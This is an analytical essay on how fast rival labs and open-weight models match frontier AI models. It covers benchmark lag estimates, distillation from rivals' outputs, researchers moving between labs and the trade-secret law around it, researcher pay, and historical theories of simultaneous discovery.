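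Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best score had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.4), so K2.6 was five months behind. But both scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled data and counts a follower as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. For the first five months of 2026, this looser test gives an average lag of four months, compared with six when the follower must have a higher score.

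### Time at the top

Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 days for its smaller relative, o1-mini.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for these figures: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer, with smaller jumps between successive leaders. The pace of releases supports the second explanation, and a typical lead now lasts about as long as the wait for the next release. SemiAnalysis calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days before o1.

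Many of these changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Seven weeks of progress at the recent rate adds about 2 points, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in mid-2026, was 12 points wide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would have been longer.

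Leads also last longer when measured by lab instead of by model, because a lab sometimes overtakes its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 passed o1-mini. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI held first place for 194 days with those two models, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 in April and kept it with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro until November, about seven months in all. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 in math after 130 days, but neither took the overall lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top since 2023 has come from the United States.

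As with GPT-3, release dates don't show exactly when labs built these models. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so OpenAI's private lead may have been longer than a year. But Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its own reasoning model five months later. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed, and the five-month gap greatly overstates how far behind it was.

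### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers have tracked open-weight models more closely than any other followers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated their average lag since 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared. By May 2026 the lag had grown slightly, to four months.

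Others have used different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a private software benchmark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, measures the same skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

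| Measured by | Date | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available since 2023 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available in 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
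| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best available | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

The newest figure is one of the shortest, but it depends on a single lab. On the same day, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber skills through most of 2025, so its 2026 figure is shorter. But the models GLM-5.2 had matched were released before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. SemiAnalysis found that open models have caught up in half the time in each new era of AI as in the one before, and took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first model of the current era. This is compatible with Epoch AI's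 finding of a nearly constant lag, because SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era, and better models had been released by then.

SemiAnalysis's figure for reasoning models also depends heavily on the choice of test. On SemiAnalysis's broader set of benchmarks, the original R1 was still well behind o1, although DeepSeek had already found a similar method. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, about twice the 130 days DeepSeek needed to match o1 in math.

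A lab can also get close to the frontier without a new method. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged Moonshot's July 2026 model to be the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. It attributed R1's closeness to a very quick switch to reasoning, but K3's to scaling up methods labs already knew.

### Public and private tests

Developers can study a public benchmark, practise on similar problems and, by accident or design, train on the questions themselves, none of which is easy with a private benchmark. In 2026 the people who run one private benchmark compared how far open models trailed closed ones on eight private tests and nine public ones. At every 5-percentage-point step on most of the tests, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open model reaching it. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on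 private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The most likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI has noticed the same pattern and warns that its own four-month estimate may be too low because of it. In CAISI's evaluation, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

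But these tests differ in more than secrecy. PortBench is also harder, so it can better separate good models from very good ones. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some private tests also aren't entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach high scores sooner. The true gap may therefore lie between the public and private figures, although the private ones are probably closer to the gap in real work. SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even when Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks.

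This changes the size of the lag more than it changes the conclusion of the argument from fast replication. Even on the private tests, the best open models are less than a year behind. But information has much more time to spread in nine months than in three, so a nine-month lag is weaker evidence that the followers were already close when the leader released its model.

### How distillation works

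In the loose sense that most people now use, distillation works like this:

1. A lab sends a large number of problems to a rival's model and saves the answers.
2. It may throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
3. It trains its own model to predict the remaining text, one token at a time, just as in pretraining.

In distillation as originally defined, the student model also learns from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next token. A rival's customers usually see only the tokens the model chose, but those are still very useful. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 8,000 tokens and receive a single score for the whole answer. When it trains on a good 8,000-token solution from another model, it gets a correction at every token. It also trains on complete solutions to problems it could never have solved by itself, and so could never have learned from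 by trial and error.

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a team can achieve by training on a rival's outputs. The team, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had first tried to copy o1 with tree search, which DeepSeek also tried and abandoned. In its second attempt, it collected tens of thousands of solutions from o1 through OpenAI's paid service, prompting carefully because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. The team then took an Alibaba math model with 72 billion parameters, trained it to write longer step-by-step solutions, and trained it again on the text from o1.

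The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. On a set of 500 other competition problems, it scored 87.2 percent to o1-preview's 85.5. One extra AIME problem is no real advantage, and o1-mini was far ahead of both. But the paper came out 74 days after o1-preview, and DeepSeek had announced its own preview 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek had worked out a way to train a reasoning model and the other team had copied answers, yet the two would look equally good at replication to anyone who compared only the dates and the AIME scores.

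Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They suspected that many of the groups then claiming to have matched o1 had used the same shortcut without admitting it. They also argued that distillation keeps a follower below its teacher and discourages young researchers from learning to solve problems from first principles.

DeepSeek's own experiments give a direct comparison between copying and discovery. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, with these results, as collected by Epoch AI:

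| Model | Parameters used per token | 2024 AIME | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

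Training on R1's outputs brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6 percent on the AIME, well above the 47 percent that a model of that size reached through DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The method worked less well for the smallest model, which reached most of R1's score on the easier MATH problems but little more than a third of it on the AIME.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of broad capability with several times less compute. The evidence is thin, and the reduction varies greatly between benchmarks. It was more than a hundredfold on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though other improvements contributed. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could replace large-scale reinforcement learning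 across many kinds of task.

Distillation therefore undermines the argument's second step, that later labs reached breakthroughs independently. If a rival matches the leader's scores by training on its outputs, the match shows that the rival had a decent pretrained model and access to the leader's service, but not whether its researchers could have had the idea. Distillation also speeds up followers, so a rival that caught up quickly might have taken much longer without the leader's work.

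Distillation can't explain everything, though. A lab that only imitates others will rarely pass them, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic must have traded first place mostly through their own work. Distillation also transfers only what the leader's model will write for its customers, which could explain why a follower's skills are uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was far behind on offensive hacking tasks, and suggested distillation as a reason. American labs try to block hacking requests, so their rivals would have fewer good examples to copy.

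### The accusations and the replies

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models began with the release of V3 in December 2024 and grew after R1 came out. In late January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of it, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to say what evidence it had. A spokesperson said only that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep its detection methods secret, but without the evidence outsiders can't tell how much text was involved or which DeepSeek model it was for.

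DeepSeek replied that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the pretrained model R1 was built on had learned from the web, which already contained text written by other AI systems. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial. The denial is also narrower than the accusation, because it covers only reasoning examples and not other possible uses of OpenAI's outputs.

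Two outside experts found the reply persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' later results with the recipe showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. DeepSeek's experiment on an Alibaba model from before o1 also supports that conclusion, because the model improved without a rival's reasoning to copy.

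Whether the method needs OpenAI's data is a separate question from whether DeepSeek used any. The first question matters more here, and we can answer it fairly well from the experts' evidence. If other teams can get similar results without a rival's outputs, DeepSeek's paper describes a real method rather than a cover story for copied answers.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimated that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to distill R1 into the Qwen models. Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with the labs it accused. Epoch AI also described attempts to identify which models' outputs a model was trained on from the words it overuses. These seem to show that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs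 to Google's, but Epoch AI was unsure how much weight they deserved. It had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

If Anthropic is right, distillation helps explain how these labs have stayed within months of the frontier. It can't explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot published such similar recipes for reasoning models in January 2025, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model only the following month.

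## Researchers who change labs

Training on the outputs of a rival's model gives a lab some of that model's abilities but not the rival's training methods. A lab can get those by hiring someone who knows them. If methods usually spread this way, labs catch up quickly because a few people who know how to do the work keep changing employers. Those people may be scarce and essential, so fast replication would not show that key researchers are easy to replace.

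Suppose ten people at lab A work out how to build a new kind of model. Two of them join lab B, which has its own version four months later. If the ten had never done the work, lab B would have had nobody to hire and might have taken years. The dates alone therefore don't show that lab B hardly needed lab A. Once the two have moved, though, lab B can carry on without lab A, so a discovery can depend on researchers who are no longer essential soon afterwards.

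### What a recruit knows

The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people have but can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that every laboratory with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one.

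AI researchers also learn things that their papers leave out, such as which settings keep a large training run stable and which results from small models still hold in a large one. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), sought-after researchers offer more than technical knowledge. They can tell which ideas are worth trying, they have already run very large experiments, and their presence draws other scientists to a lab.

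Some of the most valuable knowledge is easy to put into words, but labs rarely publish it. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to build something, only one works, and each takes a month to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 months on average. A recruit who knows that five of them fail cuts the average to three months, and a recruit who knows which one works cuts it to one month. After o1 came out, several teams spent time on tree search. Anyone from OpenAI's team could have told them whether o1 used tree search.

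Software is easier to copy than a laser because working code contains much of the know-how. For example, Moonshot reused DeepSeek-V3's published design. A lab that hires a researcher doesn't get everything the researcher relied on at their old lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams.

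### What the law allows

Many American employers use non-compete agreements, in which staff promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce such promises since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco. English courts enforce non-competes they find reasonable, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, may be able to hold researchers to them. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using strict non-competes and very high pay to keep AI researchers.

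Trade-secret law limits what people can take to a new employer. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Staff may use their general skill and experience in a new job, but not the old employer's confidential files or methods. A competitor may also work out the same method for itself or take a product apart to see how it works. When Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff was not illegal in California, but using confidential documents they had taken would be a problem (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

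Trade secret protection can even cover failed experiments. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, gives the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. But an employer would struggle to enforce this. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes how courts usually infer that a company used a stolen secret. For example, an engineer leaves with a manufacturing specification, and the rival's next product has features it previously could not make. A finished AI model gives outsiders much less evidence, and it contains no trace of the experiments its makers knew to skip.

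In the best-known suit between two AI labs, xAI accused OpenAI in September 2025 of obtaining source code and other secrets by poaching xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

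xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026, and barred xAI from filing the claim again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that interviewers routinely ask candidates about their work, and that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

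xAI was also suing Li separately. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that he admitted in writing to taking secrets. Li denies wrongdoing.

Apple's case against OpenAI is set for trial on 19 July 2027 (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)). OpenAI countersued on 27 November 2026, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). The dispute concerns consumer devices, so even a full trial may reveal little about how methods for training models spread.

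Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies increasingly use trade secret suits because they have few other ways to protect their technology (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). The threat of a suit probably deters researchers from copying files, but it does much less to stop them from steering new colleagues away from an approach that failed at their previous lab.

### Job-hopping and the spread of knowledge

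Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether these laws affect how often people change employers. They used a monthly government survey to compare college-educated men who worked in computing in different American cities. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California did so about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people outside the state, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

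Michigan provides a cleaner test because it lifted its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed a group of old statutes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Mobility fell by about 8 percent in Michigan relative to those states, and by more among specialists in narrow technical fields, the group that most resembles AI researchers.

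Patents also provide some evidence that knowledge travels with people. Almeida and Kogut (1999) examined which later patents cited important semiconductor inventions. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, the citing patents were unusually likely to come from nearby, and engineers' moves between local firms helped explain this. A citation shows that an inventor or patent examiner knew of the earlier work, but not how many months the hiring firm saved, which is what the replication lag depends on.

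In AI, the effect of hiring is hard to separate from the effect of publication. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a large shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university. Firms therefore tend to hire people whose ideas are already published. When a lab hires a paper's author and then uses the method, it is unclear whether the lab needed the author's help or only the paper.

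### Moves between AI labs

Researchers now often move between direct competitors. Nolan (2026) reported on these moves in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, using data from the company Zeki, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind was still growing, but it hired only about two people for each one who left, compared with 12 in 2023.

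Moves between labs are also lopsided. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, according to Fortune. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, while OpenAI had kept 67 percent. If methods spread mainly through people changing labs, OpenAI's methods should reach Anthropic sooner than Anthropic's reach OpenAI. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be difficult because the labs don't say when they adopt each other's methods.

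Secrecy may lead more researchers to change labs. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to stop competitors benefiting from them. Nolan notes that DeepMind's losses of researchers grew at about the same time, and that Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, the embargo slowed the spread of DeepMind's methods through papers but may have sped it up through departing researchers. The timing alone doesn't prove that the embargo drove people away, since rivals were also offering more money.

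The movement of people and ideas between labs is easiest to trace in the early work on process reward models. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, DeepMind's 2022 paper has a note that the work was "performed at DeepMind, now at OpenAI", so at least some of the researchers had changed labs. OpenAI's paper came out six months after DeepMind's. The new arrivals may have helped, but OpenAI could also have started earlier or learned from DeepMind's paper. The example also doesn't explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1, because both did so without process rewards.

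OpenAI can't have learned the mixture-of-experts design by hiring Noam Shazeer, because he announced his move from Google to OpenAI in June 2026, ten months after OpenAI had released a mixture-of-experts model of its own. Barret Zoph, Shazeer's co-author on *Switch Transformers*, could have brought the design, since he worked at OpenAI until 2024. But OpenAI could also have learned it without him, from Google's published paper and code.

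John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in the same week as Shazeer's announcement, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind, according to Nolan. These departures came years after David Baker's group built a comparable system, apparently without hiring any of these researchers, so they had nothing to do with how quickly others copied AlphaFold 2. They could affect what DeepMind and Anthropic do next in biology.

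Meta made the largest effort to hire researchers from other labs. It recruited eight from OpenAI in June 2025 alone, according to Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, which draws on news reports. They included Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. In a leaked memo, Mark Zuckerberg credited Ren with helping to create o1-mini and o3. He said another recruit, Trapit Bansal, had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

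The recipes from DeepSeek and Moonshot had been public for five months by then, and Meta had far more chips than either lab. If a recipe and compute were enough, Meta would have had little reason to pay so much for people. It evidently thought it lacked something else, perhaps know-how, judgment about what to try next, or a team that worked well.

The hiring did not bring quick success. In April 2026, more than nine months later, Epoch AI wrote that the results of Meta's hiring spree were still unclear. Axios reported that several of the recruits had soon left, some for OpenAI. This is evidence against the idea that a lab can take the lead just by hiring people who know a rival's methods. But Meta was rebuilding its whole AI programme, so the delay doesn't show how long it took to reproduce any one method.

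### Whether hires preceded the matches to o1

If hiring explains how quickly other labs matched o1, labs that had recently recruited from OpenAI should have matched it sooner than labs that had hired nobody from there.

Anthropic had the best-placed recruits. Jan Leike joined it from OpenAI in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August, five weeks before o1-preview came out. Both had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's paper on process rewards, and Schulman had led the team that invented the PPO algorithm. Yet Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model until February 2025, a month after DeepSeek and Moonshot had matched o1 in math.

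Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have hired anyone from OpenAI's reasoning team. Liang said in July 2024 that nobody who worked on DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Some may have had personal contacts in the United States, but this evidence doesn't suggest that DeepSeek depended on recruits from OpenAI.

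Google's experimental reasoning model appeared in December 2024, four months after Google rehired Shazeer from his start-up, Character.AI. He may have helped build the model, but he had not worked at OpenAI, so he could not have brought its recipe. No widely reported hire from the o1 team explains Alibaba's preview or xAI's Grok 3 either, although xAI's founders included former OpenAI staff.

So labs could match o1 within months without hiring anyone who had built it, but hiring may still have helped. Anthropic is rumoured to have reimplemented reasoning models within two weeks. If that is true, its recruits from OpenAI are an obvious possible reason, and the strongest case for the hiring explanation doesn't show up in the release dates. With so few labs, one such correction could change the ranking.

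If a lab hired a researcher from a rival before matching the rival's breakthrough, the hire would prove little by itself, because such moves are so common. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* counts 41 publicly reported moves between seven labs in the 20 months to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. The other six labs shared 17 arrivals, or about one each every seven months. These were mostly researchers prominent enough to make the news, so the true number of moves must be much higher. Almost any American lab that copied a rival would therefore have recently hired someone from a competitor. A convincing example would need a recruit who had worked on the method being copied, and a project at the new lab that began after the recruit arrived.

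### What staff records miss

Even the number of moves is uncertain. Keenable lists 41 moves on one page and 48 on another that covers the same months. Zeki's figures rely on public information, so they may omit people without public profiles. Staff at Chinese labs are even harder to find in English-language news and career sites.

Knowledge can also spread without a change of employer. Former colleagues talk, as do people who shared a supervisor or met as interns. A job interview can reveal what a rival is working on even if the candidate never joins, which is why xAI objected to Li's presentation. None of this would appear in a record of hires, so DeepSeek could have heard something from inside OpenAI even though it has no known recruits from there.

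Shared training is even harder to interpret. Two researchers who learned the same methods from the same teachers may have the same idea a few years later without having spoken since. They would have made the breakthrough independently, but it would still have depended on a small circle of people with the right training, as pool scarcity predicts.

### What the pay offers show

Companies probably wouldn't offer researchers such large sums if anyone could do the work, but high pay is consistent with two different situations. Suppose a month's lead is worth $1 billion to a lab, and a recruit has a one-in-ten chance of gaining it. The lab could sensibly pay up to $100 million, even if another lab would have made the same breakthrough a month later. Alternatively, suppose a lead is worth nothing in itself, but only 200 people can do the research and five labs want 50 each. Together the labs want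 250 people, so they bid up pay until some settle for fewer. Losing the researchers would slow the whole field for a long time only in the second case.

Changes in pay over time could help show whether labs are buying a short lead or rare ability. A lab that wants a short lead should pay most for someone who has just left the leader and knows its unreleased work, and much less a year later, when that knowledge is out of date. If it wants rare ability, it should pay nearly as much for someone who has been away from the leading labs for years.

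Google's deal for Shazeer looks more like the second kind. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him and a team of his researchers back from Character.AI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). Shazeer had left Google in 2021, so the company was not paying for fresh knowledge of a rival lab's secrets. It presumably wanted his judgment, though the price also covered his colleagues. He left for OpenAI less than two years after the deal.

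Epoch AI put a junior research scientist's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, pay at the American labs was still about twice as high. Yet DeepSeek matched o1 in math with a staff of mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. Either the American labs were paying for something that this kind of replication doesn't need, or Chinese researchers of similar ability had fewer well-paid alternatives.

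Labs may also bid for the same people because they can't easily tell who else is good. Axios describes companies repeatedly paying for "the same small circle of people". A researcher with a famous paper or a successful model is a safer choice than an unknown one, even if many unknowns could do as well. Proven researchers would then be scarce even though able ones were not, which is roughly what Altman meant by "a few shiny names". Axios reports that some of the stars worry about losing their bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the research, which gives them a reason to sell their skills now.

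Large compute budgets can raise pay too. If a researcher decides how to spend $100 million of computing time a year, choices that save 10 percent of it are worth $10 million. The same researcher would be worth a tenth as much at a lab with a tenth of the chips. Salaries could therefore rise steeply as labs buy more compute, even if good researchers became no rarer.

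## Simultaneous discovery and lost researchers in the history of science

High pay shows that labs believe their researchers matter. Scholars have long asked whether science would slow down without particular people. They first tried to answer this by collecting multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. More recently, economists have studied what happened to research fields after leading scientists died, and to German university departments after the Nazis dismissed some of their staff.

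### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a list of 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. They credited the telephone to both Bell and Gray in 1876, the discovery of Neptune to Adams and Leverrier in 1845, and the discovery of sunspots to four astronomers in 1611. Ogburn thought such coincidences showed that inventions depend mainly on what a society already knows. Need alone was not enough, since people in earlier centuries wanted to keep babies alive at least as much as people in 1922 did but lacked the knowledge to do it. Once a society had boats and steam engines, somebody would very probably combine them.

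Ogburn asked how far existing knowledge determines an invention "assuming a constant level of mental ability", so he took a supply of able people for granted and did not claim that anyone could have made these discoveries. Merton (1963) made a similar assumption in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that multiples suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. Because his argument requires many investigators, it is compatible with pool scarcity.

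Merton had gone further in 1961, when he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog. On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are singletons, those made by only one person or team.

Merton thought multiple discovery still left room for genius. He argued that a great scientist makes many discoveries, and that although somebody else would eventually have made each one, it would have taken many people to make them all. By his count, Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, which he shared with 30 other scientists. Similarly, even if rivals duplicated each of its best researcher's ideas within a year, a lab might still be unable to replace that researcher with a single hire.

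### What chance alone predicts

Simultaneous discoveries can also happen by luck. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded people reaching into an apple tree, and possible discoveries to the tree's thousand apples. Each person takes hold of one apple at random. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several and some in none.

The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution:

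P(k) = mᵏ · e⁻ᵐ / k!

P(k) is the share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make, m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, and e is about 2.718. With a thousand people and a thousand apples, m is 1. The table compares the result with the 264 multiples that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined in detail.

| Discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Number per 1,000 | Merton and Barber's multiples |
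|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 36.8% | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.1% | 1 | 11 |

In this world, scientists make about 63 percent of possible discoveries and miss the other 37 percent. Of the discoveries they make, 58 percent (36.8 divided by 63.2) have one discoverer and 42 percent have several. A historian could find many examples of multiple discovery even though most discoveries depended on one person. None of the discoveries was inevitable, because each possible discovery had the same 37 percent chance of being missed.

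Only 368 of the 1,000 people have an apple to themselves, and the other 632 share one. Most scientists would therefore find that someone else had made the same discovery, even though most discoveries had only one discoverer.

Removing one person at random loses one discovery 37 percent of the time, a trivial loss out of 632. Removing half the people lowers m to 0.5 and the number of discoveries to 393, a loss of 38 percent. So multiples can be common even when progress depends heavily on the number of researchers.

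The real figures match the model well for groups of two to four, but groups of six or more are far more common than it predicts, probably because a few ideas attract much more attention than the rest. The match also can't confirm the first two rows, which contain the most interesting numbers, because nobody can count the discoveries that nobody made and the collection left out singletons. The model also doesn't include time, so a discovery that it counts as missed during the period might be made a year or a century later.

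The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the chance model further in his 2004 book *Creativity in Science*, where he treated chance combinations of ideas as the primary cause of discovery. Logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter in his theory, but mainly because they help or limit those combinations. A brilliant scientist in a field with many ideas to combine gets more chances than others do, but is not certain of any particular result.

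### Objections to the lists

Critics of the lists object that the people on them often did not discover the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas called unequal contributions their most serious difficulty. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's and Harvey's contributions differed so widely. They kept the inverse-square law, although they thought Halley's part might have been less important than Newton's. They also listed the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley for the flying machine, although Langley's piloted aircraft crashed on both of its attempts in 1903.

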